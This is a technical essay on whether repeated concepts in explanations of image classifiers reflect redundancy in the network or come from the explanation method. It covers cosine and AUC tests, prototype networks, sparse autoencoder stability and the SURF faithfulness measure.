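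Some pairs pass both the label test and the region test. *CE-FAM* (2025) describes an explanation of a ResNet-50 in which several units have the label "fish" and mark similar regions. These units may still respond to different properties, for example if one depends on the colour of the scales and another on their texture.

### Nearly parallel vectors

The usual measure of similarity between two concept vectors is the cosine of the angle between them:

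$$\cos(v_i, v_j) = \frac{v_i \cdot v_j}{\lVert v_i\rVert\,\lVert v_j\rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for parallel vectors and 0 for perpendicular ones. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) uses it to measure redundancy in a set of units by representing each unit's meaning as a vector, finding each unit's highest cosine similarity with any other unit, and averaging these values. The paper warns that units with similar meanings don't necessarily have similar functions. Zebra stripes and the stripes of a striped boarfish have similar meanings, but a model that has to tell the two animals apart may use them very differently.

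Concept vectors can also be nearly parallel because the concepts often appear together in the images used to find them. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2025) reports similar vectors for concepts such as "beard" and "necktie", which often occur together in CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces.

For example, suppose a network represents beards and neckties on two perpendicular axes. Half of the faces have a beard, and a necktie appears with 80% of the bearded faces and 20% of the others. A simple way to find the "beard" vector is to subtract the average activation for faces without a beard from the average for faces with one. This gives (1, 0.6), because bearded faces appear with neckties more often. The "necktie" vector, found the same way, is (0.6, 1). The cosine between the two vectors is 0.88, an angle of only 28 degrees.

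In *ConceptBasis*, Zhou and Gerych (2026) measured how much of the overlap comes from such correlations, using 256 concepts in photographs of objects and a model trained to match pictures with captions. When they calculated each vector from averages, as above, the typical overlap (the square root of the average squared cosine) was 0.171. When they estimated all the vectors together, which corrects each one for the other concepts, it fell to 0.111, so about a third of the overlap came from the estimation method. The rest may be real, but the correction only covers those 256 concepts.

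Erogullari and colleagues instead added a penalty that pushes the concept vectors towards right angles. The vectors became almost perfectly perpendicular and still separated pictures with a concept from pictures without it nearly as well as before. The network had not changed, so a small angle between two concept vectors is weak evidence that the network itself duplicates anything. A small angle does matter for importance scores, though. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) points out that if a concept's vector is entangled with another's, its TCAV score includes the other concept's effect.

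The test can also miss real copies. If two identical wing detectors are each a single unit, their directions are those units' axes, which are always perpendicular, even if the units have the same activation for every picture.

### The same information

A more general test measures how well one concept's score predicts whether another concept is present. The usual metric is the AUC, the probability that a random picture with the second concept gets a higher score than a random picture without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

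A high AUC could simply reflect the pictures. In the example above, knowing only whether a face truly has a beard already predicts neckties with an AUC of 0.8. *Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation* (2023) therefore compares each prediction with the one that the true labels allow:

$$E_{ij} = \text{AUC}(\text{score } i \to \text{concept } j) - \text{AUC}(\text{label } i \to \text{concept } j)$$

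If the true beard labels predict neckties with an AUC of 0.8 and the network's beard score does too, the correlation between beards and neckties in the data fully explains the score's AUC. If the score's AUC is 0.95, the excess of 0.15 shows that the score contains information about neckties that the beard labels don't provide. The paper combines the differences for all pairs of concepts into one number between 0 and 1, the Oracle Impurity Score.

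*CHOQOLATE* (Kazmierczak, Cohen and Clausel, 2026) studies bottleneck models built on CLIP, a model that places pictures and words in one shared space. A concept's score is the similarity between the picture and the concept's name. In a dataset of cats, dogs and cars, the scores for "hair", "muzzle" and "tail" were strongly correlated, and "tail" was active even for pictures that showed only a cat's face. The three concepts name different parts of the animal, but their scores carry much of the same information and are probably more correlated than the appearance of those parts in the pictures.

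Several concepts together may predict one that none of them predicts alone, so testing pairs can miss redundancy. The Niche Impurity Score, used in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026), addresses this by setting aside the concepts most closely tied to a given concept and measuring how well all the others together predict it.

### Interchangeability

Two concepts are interchangeable if the network can lose either one without much effect, but not both. Let $\Delta_S$ be the amount by which the class score falls when a researcher removes the concepts in the set $S$. The test compares the joint removal with the two separate ones:

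$$R_{ij} = \Delta_{\{i,j\}} - \Delta_{\{i\}} - \Delta_{\{j\}}$$

In the earlier albatross example, the class score depends on the maximum of the wing detectors, so removing one of two leaves the score unchanged and removing both lowers it by 4. $R$ is therefore 4 for the pair. For a wing detector and the beak, $R$ is 0 because their effects add up. If the score used the minimum of the two wing detectors, the network would need both. Removing either one would lower the score by 4, the same as removing both, so $R$ would be −4. Kazmierczak and colleagues build their classifier from such maxima and minima of concept pairs, so its learned weights show which concepts can substitute for each other and which have to occur together. *Hedonic Neurons* (2025) applies the removal test to language models, with the sign reversed.

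Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, removed pairs of units from a small network that recognised handwritten digits with 94.6% accuracy. Removing two units together generally did more damage than the two separate removals combined. Meyes and colleagues conclude that some of the network's representations are redundant and that this redundancy makes the network more robust to damage.

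This is good evidence of compensation, but not necessarily of shared information, because Meyes and colleagues measured accuracy instead of class scores. Suppose the correct digit leads by 5 points and two unrelated units each contribute 3 points to that lead. Removing one unit leaves a lead of 2, while removing both puts the correct digit 1 point behind. The prediction changes only when both units are removed, even though $R$ is 0 for the scores.

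The pairwise test also fails when there are more than two copies. With five identical wing detectors, removing any two has no effect, so $R$ is 0 for every pair. Only removing all five reveals that they matter.

A concept that the network doesn't use can also be removed without effect. *Enhancing Interpretable Image Classification Through LLM Agents and Conditional Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) calls a concept redundant if another one is active for exactly the same pictures or if it contributes to no class. A concept that contributes to no class is irrelevant rather than redundant, since no other concept makes it unnecessary.

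### Wings, snow and eyes

Two concepts may not be redundant even if they share a label and large boxes around them overlap. Suppose an explanation lists "wing" twice, with one concept responding to the dark tip of the wing and the other to the wing bar, a pale stripe across the wing. Two species can have the same wing bar and different tips, so a network that lost one of the concepts might confuse them. Changing only the colour of the tip in a photograph would show whether both concepts react.

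A harder case is a pair of concepts that always occur together in the training pictures, because they may be redundant on that dataset but not on another. Suppose that every picture with snow also shows the skis of a snowmobile, and every picture with skis also shows snow. The example pictures for the two concepts are then the same, so a linear classifier finds the same vector for both. The network may still have separate detectors for snow and skis. A picture of a snowmobile in a showroom would reveal this, because only the ski detector should respond. Zhang, Lin and colleagues make a related distinction for sparse autoencoders, between neurons that match a concept on the available data and neurons that also match it elsewhere in activation space.

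A left-eye detector and a right-eye detector respond to different parts of the face, but both get the label "eye" if the label set doesn't distinguish left from right. In frontal portraits, each detector's activation predicts the other's almost perfectly. If the network needs only one eye to recognise a face, the two detectors are also interchangeable in these portraits. In a profile view, only one eye is visible, and removing its detector could change the network's output.

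| Pair | Label | Region | Information | Interchangeable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wing tip and wing bar | Same | May overlap | Different | No, if species differ in only one |
| Snow and skis | Different | Different | Same in training pictures only | Not in a showroom |
| Left eye and right eye | Same | Different | Nearly the same in frontal views | Possibly, in frontal views |

### Units with several concepts and concepts with several classes

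One unit can also respond to several concepts, which complicates any count of copies. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 randomly chosen units and judged that 31% responded to at least some unrelated concepts. In an illustration from Zhang, Lin and colleagues, three neurons are active for tigers, and one is also active for cars. An explanation could list "tiger" three times, and the network might recognise tigers just as well without the neuron that is also active for cars, but removing that neuron could make the network worse at recognising cars. Whether a unit is redundant therefore depends on which class scores the test includes.

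Conversely, a single concept can serve several classes. When Meyes and colleagues removed one particular unit from their digit network, accuracy fell by more than 80 percentage points on each of the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9. An explanation of each digit would list this unit, so a count of the entries in all the explanations would include it at least four times, although the network contains it only once. The same applies to ProtoPool, where species share prototypes by design. In ProtoPNet, by contrast, each species has its own prototypes, so prototypes of similar heads in two species' explanations are separate vectors.

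### Synonyms in the vocabulary

The number of repetitions also depends on how many synonyms a method's vocabulary contains. Peirone, Pistilli and colleagues (2026), in *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings*, describe images with a vocabulary of 15,000 terms taken from captions. Their method, GRACE, explains the image vectors of models such as CLIP, not the decisions of an ordinary classifier. To measure redundancy, they grouped the terms into 120 clusters by running k-means on the model's text vectors. One cluster contained "kitchen", "small kitchen" and "kitchen pantry", and another contained "staring" and "gazing".

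The 25 most active terms for each class fell into a median of 16 clusters, so a typical list had nine more terms than clusters. Some repetition is natural, since the terms for one class should be related, but 25 random terms would fall into about 23 clusters if all clusters were equally large. GRACE also has a calibration step, in which a small network reduces the weight of less relevant terms for each picture. Without this step, the median fell to nine clusters. The underlying vision model was frozen in both cases, so the difference came from the explanation method.

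Synonyms can also hide a concept. Zhou and Gerych tested SpLiCE, a method that rebuilds a picture's vector from as few words as possible. If "tiger" is enough for the reconstruction, "animal" may get a weight of zero. On average, a concept's word had zero weight in 92.7% of the pictures that showed the concept, and 41 of 174 words had zero weight in every picture they described. A word's absence from the reconstruction is therefore not evidence that the model fails to represent the concept.

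Removing similar words from the vocabulary shortens the lists, but words that look redundant can still be useful. In a test on videos, Peirone and colleagues reduced a vocabulary of 2,139 words to 343, the number of directions needed to cover 90% of the variation in the word vectors. The correlation between GRACE's similarity ratings and human ones fell from 0.56 to 0.51. With 79 words, it was 0.42.

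## Whether the repetition lies in the network or in the explanation

An explanation that lists a bird's neck five times may suggest that the network is larger than its task requires. Written out, the argument is:

1. The explanation repeats a concept.
2. The repetition reflects the network, not the method that produced the explanation.
3. The repeated features carry the same information.
4. A network has such features only if its capacity exceeds the task's needs. The network is therefore overparameterised.
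5. As a practical corollary, someone could remove the copies without loss.

Premise 1 is easy to check once someone has chosen a criterion, such as the same label or the same image region. Premise 2 depends on what counts as the method. For an extractor, the method is the algorithm and its settings, and the network exists independently of both. The distinction is less clear for part-prototype networks because their prototypes belong to the classifier, so a repeated prototype is always literally in the network. But premise 4 is about capacity. If a species has ten prototypes only because a researcher chose that number, their repetition isn't evidence about the size of the convolutional layers that supply the features. For these networks, premise 2 has to mean that the repetition comes from the learned features rather than from the number of prototypes or the training objective.

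### Five necks for one grebe

In *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models*, Sinhamahapatra, Heidemann and colleagues (2022) trained ProtoPNet on the 200 bird species and inspected all ten prototypes of several species. For the western grebe, a water bird, five of the ten prototypes show the white neck. The red-breasted merganser has two neck prototypes and two background prototypes. In a second network, trained on 30 ImageNet classes, three of the snowmobile's prototypes show skis. Sinhamahapatra and colleagues suspect that ten prototypes are too many for some classes. MACE also used a fixed ten concepts per class, and its paper mentions repetition too.

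Another of their experiments suggests that the number of prototypes isn't the whole explanation. They generated pictures of solid shapes in three classes. Each class had two shapes that occurred in no other class, and ProtoPNet had two prototypes per class, one for each of these shapes. The two prototypes of each class were still similar. One shape is enough to identify the class, so training doesn't push the network to learn the other. ProtoPNet's loss terms don't reward diversity, and here that seems to have been enough to cause repetition. For the grebe, the number of prototypes and the training objective may both have contributed.

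A single network can have very different amounts of repetition under different training objectives. DINOv2 uses two sets of prototypes during training, one for whole images and one for patches, though neither set explains a classifier's decisions. According to *Why Prototypes Collapse* (2025), 98% of the whole-image prototypes had collapsed into near-copies, compared with 15.9% of the patch prototypes. The paper attributes the collapse to training the prototypes and the rest of the network under the same loss, and proposes a separate objective for the prototypes.

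*This Looks Distinctly Like That* traces the problem further back, to *neural collapse*. Late in training, cross-entropy pulls the features of each class towards their common average $\mu_c$. If every patch of a species ended up with the same feature vector, all the prototypes $p_{c,k}$ of that species would follow:

$$p_{c,k} \to \mu_c \quad \text{for every } k$$

The repetition would then lie in the features, so premise 2 would be true, although its cause would be the loss, not the number of units. But complete collapse is an idealisation. If all patches of a grebe had the same vector, the similarity map would be flat and no prototype could single out the neck. Partial collapse is more plausible, and it could make a grebe's neck and head hard to tell apart in activation space.

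### Ten attention heads for ten prototypes

*Diverse by Design* (Lin and Wright, 2026) shows a ProtoPNet that placed six of its ten prototypes for one class on nearly the same wing pattern. The paper's alternative, DAPL (diversity-aware prototype learning), inserts a self-attention layer with ten heads between the convolutional layers and the prototypes. Each head combines information from different positions differently, producing ten versions of the feature maps. DAPL compares each of a species' ten prototypes with the output of only one head. An extra loss term pushes a head's output to resemble its own prototypes more than those of other heads. An optional foreground term, which requires an outline of the bird in every training picture, penalises prototypes that respond to the background.

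Lin and Wright measure the result with two scores. They assign a prototype to a part, such as the beak, if the prototype's active region covers more than 20% of that part. Precision is the share of prototypes assigned to at least one part, and recall is the share of parts with at least one prototype. The two scores are

$$\text{Coverage} = \frac{2 \cdot \text{Precision} \cdot \text{Recall}}{\text{Precision} + \text{Recall}}, \qquad \text{Diversity} = 1 - \frac{\text{Redundancy} + \text{Imbalance}}{2}$$

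If all ten prototypes lay on the same one of the 15 annotated parts, precision would be 1, recall 1/15 and Coverage only 0.125. Redundancy is the overlap (IoU) between prototypes assigned to the same part, so two wing prototypes are redundant only to the extent that they mark the same pixels. Imbalance is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every part has the same number of prototypes and close to 1 when one part has nearly all of them.

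All the compared networks were trained on the CUB bird dataset. ProtoPShare lets species share prototypes, and PixPNet ties each prototype more closely to particular pixels.

| Network | Diversity | Coverage | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 0.152 | 0.443 | 76.13% |
| ProtoPShare | 0.184 | 0.594 | 74.40% |
| DAPL | 0.277 | 0.589 | 81.57% |
| DAPL with foreground training | 0.427 | 0.596 | 81.69% |
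| PixPNet | 0.450 | 0.250 | 76.68% |

DAPL has more layers than ProtoPNet but shows less repetition, whereas it would be expected to show more if repetition simply reflected size. DAPL adds attention layers, the one-to-one pairing and the extra loss term, so the comparison can't show which change was responsible. Attention alters the features themselves, and could account for the gain of more than five points in accuracy and possibly for much of the first rise in Diversity, from 0.152 to 0.277. A ProtoPNet with the same attention layers but no pairing would be an obvious control.

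The step to foreground training is easier to interpret because it changes the loss but not the architecture. It raised Diversity from 0.277 to 0.427, more than half of the total gain, while accuracy barely changed. The size of the network can't explain that rise, but the number of copies still may not have fallen. Diversity combines overlap and imbalance, so moving prototypes from the background to neglected parts of the bird can raise the score without separating any two copies. Reporting Redundancy and Imbalance separately would show whether the number of copies fell.

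A network's design can also prevent much of the repetition. *OPAL* (Carretero, Angulo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a network in which all prototypes compete at every position, as in PIP-Net. Two prototypes therefore can't both respond strongly to the same spot on a neck, though they can respond to neighbouring spots. The class score is highest when all the prototypes of a class respond equally, so training favours using all of them. Both rules apply whatever the convolutional layers would otherwise have learned, so a varied list of prototypes from this network is no more informative about its capacity than a repetitive list from ProtoPNet.

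### One set of activations, thousands of duplicates

Extractors allow a cleaner test of premise 2, because the method can change while the network stays the same. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) did this in *Beyond SAEs* with activations from CLIP, using dictionaries of 12,288 concept vectors. Their method, ConSDL, replaces the encoder of a sparse autoencoder with a separate search for the best concept amounts for each input. Without a penalty on similar concepts, 5,564 of the vectors were duplicates, pointing in nearly the same direction as another vector. Adding a penalty on similar concepts that are active for the same input reduced the number of duplicates to one.

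CLIP had not changed, so the method alone caused duplicates in about 45% of the dictionary. This is strong evidence against assuming premise 2, at least for sparse dictionaries without such a penalty.

The size of the dictionary matters too. In a ConSDL dictionary of 3,072 vectors, one concept stood for golden retrievers. In the dictionary of 12,288, six concepts were similar to it, including ones for fur, tails, muzzle shapes and puppies. The six were distinct, since the cosine between any two was only about 0.5 and they were active for partly different pictures, but a reader who named them all "golden retriever" would count them as repetitions. Choi and colleagues also allowed about four times as many active concepts in the larger dictionary, so the split may not be due to its size alone. Two ordinary kinds of sparse autoencoder kept almost the same retriever concept at both sizes, so splitting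 also depends on the algorithm.

Names can also make concepts seem repeated. In *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (2024), Schrodi, Schur and colleagues extracted concepts with NMF, trained a new linear classifier on them, and named some of them by hand. They used between half and five times as many concepts as classes, and accuracy rose with the number of concepts, which is a reason to use many. In one example, the classifier mistook an electric ray for a stingray. The concept they had named "blue dotted ray skin" added 1.67 to the stingray score, while the one they had named "dotted ray skin" subtracted 0.93. Because the two concepts had opposite effects, their similarity lay mainly in the names.

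### Dictionaries that change between runs

If a repeated concept belongs to the network, running the extractor again should find it again. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, tested this by training each extractor four times on the same activations and changing only the random seed. They matched the concept vectors $d_i$ of one run with the vectors $d'_j$ of another in the best possible one-to-one order $\pi$, and averaged the cosines:

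$$\text{Stability} = \max_\pi \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i \cdot d'_{\pi(i)}$$

All vectors have length 1, so identical dictionaries score 1. On DINOv2, the Top-K autoencoder scored 0.54 and the standard one 0.71, while two variants of NMF scored 0.93. But the NMF variants reconstructed the activations much less well, explaining 55% and 67% of their variance, compared with 90% for Top-K. In one example, the closest vector in another run to the second most important concept for "rabbit" had a cosine similarity of only 0.58.

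As a first approximation, Fel, Lubana and colleagues take an average of 0.54 to mean that about half of the concepts return and the rest are new. It could also mean that most concepts shift somewhat. Either way, a single run is poor evidence for how often the network represents something. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello also argue on theoretical grounds in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) that different training runs are likely to produce different dictionaries.

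Fel, Lubana and colleagues proposed fixing this by building each concept vector as a weighted average of real activations, with a small correction. In practice, they average the centres of 32,000 clusters. Stability rose to 0.93, and the autoencoder still explained 89% of the variance.

Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, object that every run had started from the same cluster centres. The dictionaries were identical before training began, so their agreement afterwards didn't show that the runs had converged. To check, Brzozowski and Chung gave an ordinary Top-K autoencoder the same starting point. On DINOv2 activations for pictures of rabbits, they measured the distance between two runs, which is 1 minus the average cosine:

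| Autoencoder | Distance between runs |
|---|---|
| Ordinary, random start | 0.433 |
| Archetypal, shared start | 0.243 |
| Ordinary, shared start | 0.068 |

The ordinary autoencoder with a shared start was by far the most stable, so the shared start explains the agreement better than the archetypal constraint does. For archetypal autoencoders trained on a language model from random starts, the distance between runs fell during training from 0.88 to about 0.35, but for ordinary autoencoders it fell to about 0.17. The experiments cover one class of pictures and one layer of one language model, so the constraint may still help elsewhere. But they show that a stability score means little if the runs share their starting point.

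Instability also doesn't prove that the extractor invented a concept. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found that stable features carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction, and that each unstable feature has little effect. Together, however, the unstable features reflect low-dimensional structure that recurs across runs, and each autoencoder divides this structure differently. Five neck concepts that change with every seed might therefore come from a real neck subspace in the network, with two or three dimensions, that the extractor divided into five.

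### Faithfulness without deletion

Even a stable explanation may misdescribe how the network computes its class scores, in which case repeated concepts in the explanation are weak evidence about the network. The most common test of faithfulness deletes concepts in order of importance and measures how quickly the accuracy or class score falls. Kumar and Ahuja, in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, give two reasons why this test can mislead. First, it is unclear how to delete a concept, since greying out its pixels or setting its amount to zero may leave part of it in place or damage other concepts. Second, the altered picture or activations may be unlike anything in the training data, where a network can behave unpredictably, so the score may drop sharply because the input is strange rather than because the concept is important. Repetition adds a further problem,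 because deleting one of several copies of a concept may change nothing.

Their alternative, SURF (surrogate faithfulness), deletes nothing. It predicts the class scores from the explanation alone, using simple arithmetic that stands in for the reader's own reasoning:

$$\hat{S}_c = \sum_k \alpha_{c,k}\, P_{c,k}(h)$$

Here $h$ contains the picture's activations in the final layer, $P_{c,k}(h)$ is the amount of concept $k$ that the extractor finds for class $c$, and $\alpha_{c,k}$ is the concept's importance score. This simple stand-in for the network is called a *linear surrogate*. SURF compares its scores with the network's real ones for all classes, and then does the same for the probabilities. If $p_c$ is the network's probability for class $c$ and $\hat{p}_c$ is the surrogate's, the probability error for one picture is

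$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_c \lvert p_c - \hat{p}_c \rvert$$

The error is 0 when the probabilities agree exactly and 1 when they don't overlap. The earlier ICE and ConceptSHAP measures also use surrogates, but they rebuild the layer's activations and pass them through the real network. Neither uses the importance scores, and the ConceptSHAP measure also trains an extra network with about a million parameters.

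Kumar and Ahuja checked all of these measures on explanations whose quality they knew in advance. The best possible explanation of a final linear layer is the layer's own weights, so they used these as the concepts and importance scores. They then replaced the importance scores with random numbers, and finally the concepts too. A good measure should give zero error for the original weights and a larger error after each replacement. The table gives the average probability error for a ResNet-50 trained to recognise 101 kinds of object.

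| Measure | Perfect explanation | Random importance | Random concepts and importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptSHAP, cross-entropy version | 0.865 | 0.865 | 0.125 |
| ConceptSHAP, absolute-error version | 0.883 | 0.883 | 0.883 |
| ICE | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.882 |
| SURF | 0.000 | 0.862 | 0.883 |

The cross-entropy version of the ConceptSHAP measure rated random concepts far better than the perfect explanation, presumably because its extra network had learned to make up for them. The ICE measure detected random concepts but not random importance scores. Only SURF ranked the three explanations correctly. With random importance scores, the SURF surrogate still picked the same class as the network for 97.5% of pictures, so agreement on the top class is a poor measure of faithfulness.

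Kumar and Ahuja then used SURF to test seven extractors on the same network, with five concepts per class. One of them, CDISCO, finds concepts with a matrix factorisation related to PCA and scores them with gradients.

| Extractor | Probability error | Same top class as the network |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.195 | 99.2% |
| HU-MCD | 0.384 | 99.7% |
| MCD | 0.426 | 99.4% |
| ICE | 0.628 | 98.9% |
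| CRAFT | 0.878 | 90.6% |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.882 | 6.3% |
| CDISCO | 0.932 | 0.2% |

Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the seven is faithful. That is somewhat harsh on methods such as CRAFT and ICE, which find the concepts of a class using only pictures of that class. SURF also applies those concepts to pictures of every other class, which a user does not do when asking why the network labelled one picture "shovel". Even so, the probabilities these explanations imply are far from the network's own, so a repeated concept in them needs independent confirmation.

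SURF can't detect repetition. In the earlier example, the class score is 2 times the amount of "beak" plus 4 times the amount of "plumage". Listing "beak" twice, each time with an importance of 1, gives the same surrogate score for every picture and therefore the same error. So a faithful explanation can still contain copies that the extractor made. SURF also works only for the final layer, because in earlier layers the class score is not a weighted sum of the activations.

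It is more useful for choosing the number of concepts, which developers of extractors have mostly set arbitrarily. When Kumar and Ahuja increased the number, the errors of MCD and HU-MCD fell steadily and then levelled off, so the start of the plateau is a natural place to stop adding concepts. The sparse autoencoder improved at first and then fluctuated. CDISCO, CRAFT, ConceptSHAP and ICE improved only slightly or got worse, so adding concepts to those four mostly makes the explanation longer to read.

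### Separating the two sources

Four checks can help find the source of a repetition. The western grebe is a useful test case because the number of prototypes, the objective and the features could each explain its five neck prototypes.

The first test is to vary the number of concepts. For the grebe, this means retraining ProtoPNet with, for example, two, five, ten and twenty prototypes per species. If the number of neck prototypes rises with the total while accuracy stays the same, the extra ones are probably caused by the setting. With a concept extractor, the number can be changed without retraining the network, and SURF can show where the extractor's errors level off as concepts are added. Copies that appear only beyond that point probably come from asking for too many concepts. If two neck concepts appear at every setting, the network's features may really contain both.

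The next step is to rerun the method with new seeds. Each run needs its own random starting point, for the reason Brzozowski and Chung give. They also recommend subtracting the average activation first. In DINOv2, the cluster centres had an average cosine of 0.30 with one another before this correction and about 0 afterwards, so uncorrected vectors look more alike than they are. Duplicates can also inflate agreement between runs. In the CLIP experiment, the dictionary with thousands of duplicates scored 0.85 for consistency between runs and the one with a single duplicate scored 0.78, but the first score fell once Choi and colleagues removed the duplicates. The subspaces that groups of similar concepts span are also worth comparing, since these may recur when the individual vectors don't.

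The third check is to run extractors with different constraints on the same layer and compare the results, including one extractor that penalises similar concepts. If that extractor reconstructs the activations as well as the others without producing copies, the copies weren't needed to describe the layer. Agreement between extractors is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of them assume that activations are sums of concept vectors and may make the same mistakes. Extractors can also miss real copies. If two neck units always have identical activations, an extractor can describe both with one vector, and the explanation will list the neck once. Correlating the activations of individual units would reveal such a pair.

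Finally, a researcher has to intervene in the network's convolutional layers, on the units or directions that respond to the grebe's neck. Deleting prototypes isn't enough, because ProtoPNet's class score is a sum, so removing all five neck prototypes always lowers it by exactly as much as the five separate removals combined, whether or not they are copies. To avoid the unnatural activations that Kumar and Ahuja warn about, the researcher can replace the values of the units or directions with those from similar pictures in which the neck is hidden, first one at a time and then all together. If the class score hardly changes when they are replaced separately but falls sharply when they are replaced together, the network itself contains features that can stand in for each other, and premise 2 is true for the grebe's neck.

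## Whether redundant features mean the network is overparameterised

Even if these checks confirm that a network has several features for a grebe's neck, the argument that this repetition shows overparameterisation still depends on two premises. Premise 3 is that the features carry the same information, and premise 4 is that a network has such features only if its capacity exceeds what its task requires. Premise 4 is hard to test as stated because researchers define excess capacity in several ways.

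### Definitions that can disagree

Researchers may call a network overparameterised if:

- it has more parameters than training examples,
- it can interpolate, which means fitting the training data with zero error,
- a layer is wider than a critical width, beyond which additional neurons repeat information that the layer already contains,
- someone can prune it, removing weights or units without loss, or
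- a narrower network could compute exactly the same function.

*An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (Doimo, 2025) analyses classifiers with more than 10 million parameters, trained on 50,000 pictures (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100) or 1.2 million (ImageNet). All of them are overparameterised by the first definition. Networks of this kind can fit randomly assigned labels, so they seem to meet the second definition too. But in *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks* (Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues, 2021), a ResNet-50 with four times the usual number of channels still misclassified about 8% of the ImageNet pictures it was trained on. It was trained with random crops and weight decay (a penalty on large weights), which both make a perfect fit harder, so it might have interpolated under other conditions.

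Prunability and redundancy can also differ, as Casper, Boix and colleagues (2019) prove in *Frivolous Units*. They call a unit prunable if removing it barely changes the network's outputs, and redundant if its activations are a weighted sum of the activations of other units in the layer. For example, suppose a wing detector with activation 1 and weight 4 contributes 4 points to a class score. There are several ways to add a second unit without changing the score.

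| Second unit | Weights of the two units | Redundant | Prunable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the wing detector | 4 and 0 | Yes | Yes |
| Unrelated unit | 4 and 0 | No | Yes |
| Copy of the wing detector | 52 and −48 | Yes | No |

In the last row, deleting the copy would raise the contribution from 4 to 52. All three wider networks are overparameterised by the last definition, because one unit could replace two. But one of them contains no copies, so a network can have excess width without redundancy.

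### Exact copies and near copies

Premise 4 is true for exact copies. Only the sum of their outgoing weights matters, so one unit can replace them, and the network is wider than its function requires.

Activations alone, however, do not reliably show what a network computes. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) trained networks with two hidden neurons on XOR, a small logic problem, and found two families of solutions with very different activations. They then took a solution from one family, added a neuron with an outgoing weight of zero, duplicated it and rescaled both copies. This did not change the network's function, but it made the similarities between its activations for different inputs resemble those of the other family. A method that extracts concepts from activations alone could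 therefore report concepts from neurons that have no effect on the output.

Training a "student" network to imitate a "teacher" tests premise 4 when the required width is known, because the task needs only as many neurons as the teacher has. According to *Expand-and-Cluster* (2023), students that are too wide contain approximate duplicates of the teacher's neurons, along with others that point in arbitrary directions. Clustering the neurons of several students and merging each cluster of duplicates recovers the smaller network. *Should Under-parameterized Student Networks Copy or Average Teacher Weights?* (2023) studies a student with $n$ neurons and a teacher with more. Among arrangements in which student neurons copy or average teacher neurons, the best has $n-1$ student neurons that each copy one teacher neuron and a last one that approximates the sum of the rest, so the student has no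 duplicates. The proof assumes perpendicular teacher neurons and one particular activation function, so it may not extend to image classifiers.

Real copies are rarely exact, and small differences can matter. Mele, Castagna and colleagues (2026), in *Coarse-Graining Hidden Representations*, looked for the smallest set of student neurons that preserves what the whole layer distinguishes. They recorded only whether each neuron's activation was positive or negative, which gives one pattern of signs $\phi$ per input, and then minimised the *mapping entropy*:

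$$S = \sum_\phi p(\phi) \log \frac{p(\phi)}{\bar{p}(\phi)}$$

Here $p(\phi)$ is the frequency of a pattern, and $\bar{p}(\phi)$ is the frequency inferred from the retained neurons alone. When 25 student neurons exactly copied five teacher neurons, the method picked five students, one for each teacher neuron. With trained students, it needed 15 to represent all five teacher neurons equally. In a smaller trained network, the method needed four neurons instead of two, although the average student had a cosine similarity of about 0.999 with its teacher neuron.

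Near copies therefore don't carry exactly the same information, although the differences may not affect the output. In two small classifiers with 30 hidden neurons, the selected subsets were usually more accurate than random subsets of the same size, especially when few neurons remained. So Premise 3 is at best approximately true for trained neurons, and how well it holds depends on the number of neurons compared at a time.

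### A wider AlexNet

In an early experiment on real photographs, reported in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) removed AlexNet's fully connected layers, widened its fifth convolutional layer from 256 to 768 units and trained the network on Places365. Accuracy was about half a percentage point lower than for the standard network, but the fifth layer had many more unique detectors, meaning distinct labels that match at least one unit. Widening the layer to 1,024 or 2,048 units added few further labels. They suggest that AlexNet had reached its limit in separating concepts, or that more concepts don't help with recognising scenes.

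Tripling the width added many new labels without any gain in accuracy, which suggests that extra capacity doesn't mainly produce copies. Beyond 768 units, most of the additional units must have repeated existing labels or matched none, but we can't tell which from the number of unique detectors. The first comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of width, because the wider networks lacked the fully connected layers.

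Counting labels is a poor way to measure capacity, because the number of detectors can also change when the width doesn't. Batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's activations during training, greatly reduced the number of detectors in an AlexNet of standard width, while accuracy rose from about 50.0% to 50.5%.

### Clones in the final layer

Doimo and colleagues avoided labels altogether and removed neurons at random. They trained networks on three tasks:

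- parity MNIST, where the network decides whether a handwritten digit is odd or even,
- CIFAR-10, and
- CIFAR-100.

The final hidden layer had 512 neurons for the first two tasks and 1,024 for CIFAR-100. They drew 500 random subsets of every size from each layer's neurons, set all other neurons in the layer to zero and measured the test error without retraining.

Above a critical size, the error $E$ of a subset of $w$ neurons followed a simple law:

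$$E(w) - E_\infty \propto \frac{1}{\sqrt{w}}$$

$E_\infty$ is the error of 20 of the widest networks combined. A random subset of $m$ neurons has an excess error over $E_\infty$ proportional to $1/\sqrt{m}$, so a subset of 400 neurons has half the excess error of a subset of 100. The typical error of an average of $m$ independent measurements falls at the same rate. A random subset also had about the same error as a complete network whose final layer was only as wide as the subset.

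The second test was whether a subset contains the information in the rest of the layer. Doimo and colleagues used linear regression to predict the activations of the full layer, $x^{(W)}$, from those of the subset, $x^{(w)}$:

$$\hat{x}^{(W)} = A\,x^{(w)}$$

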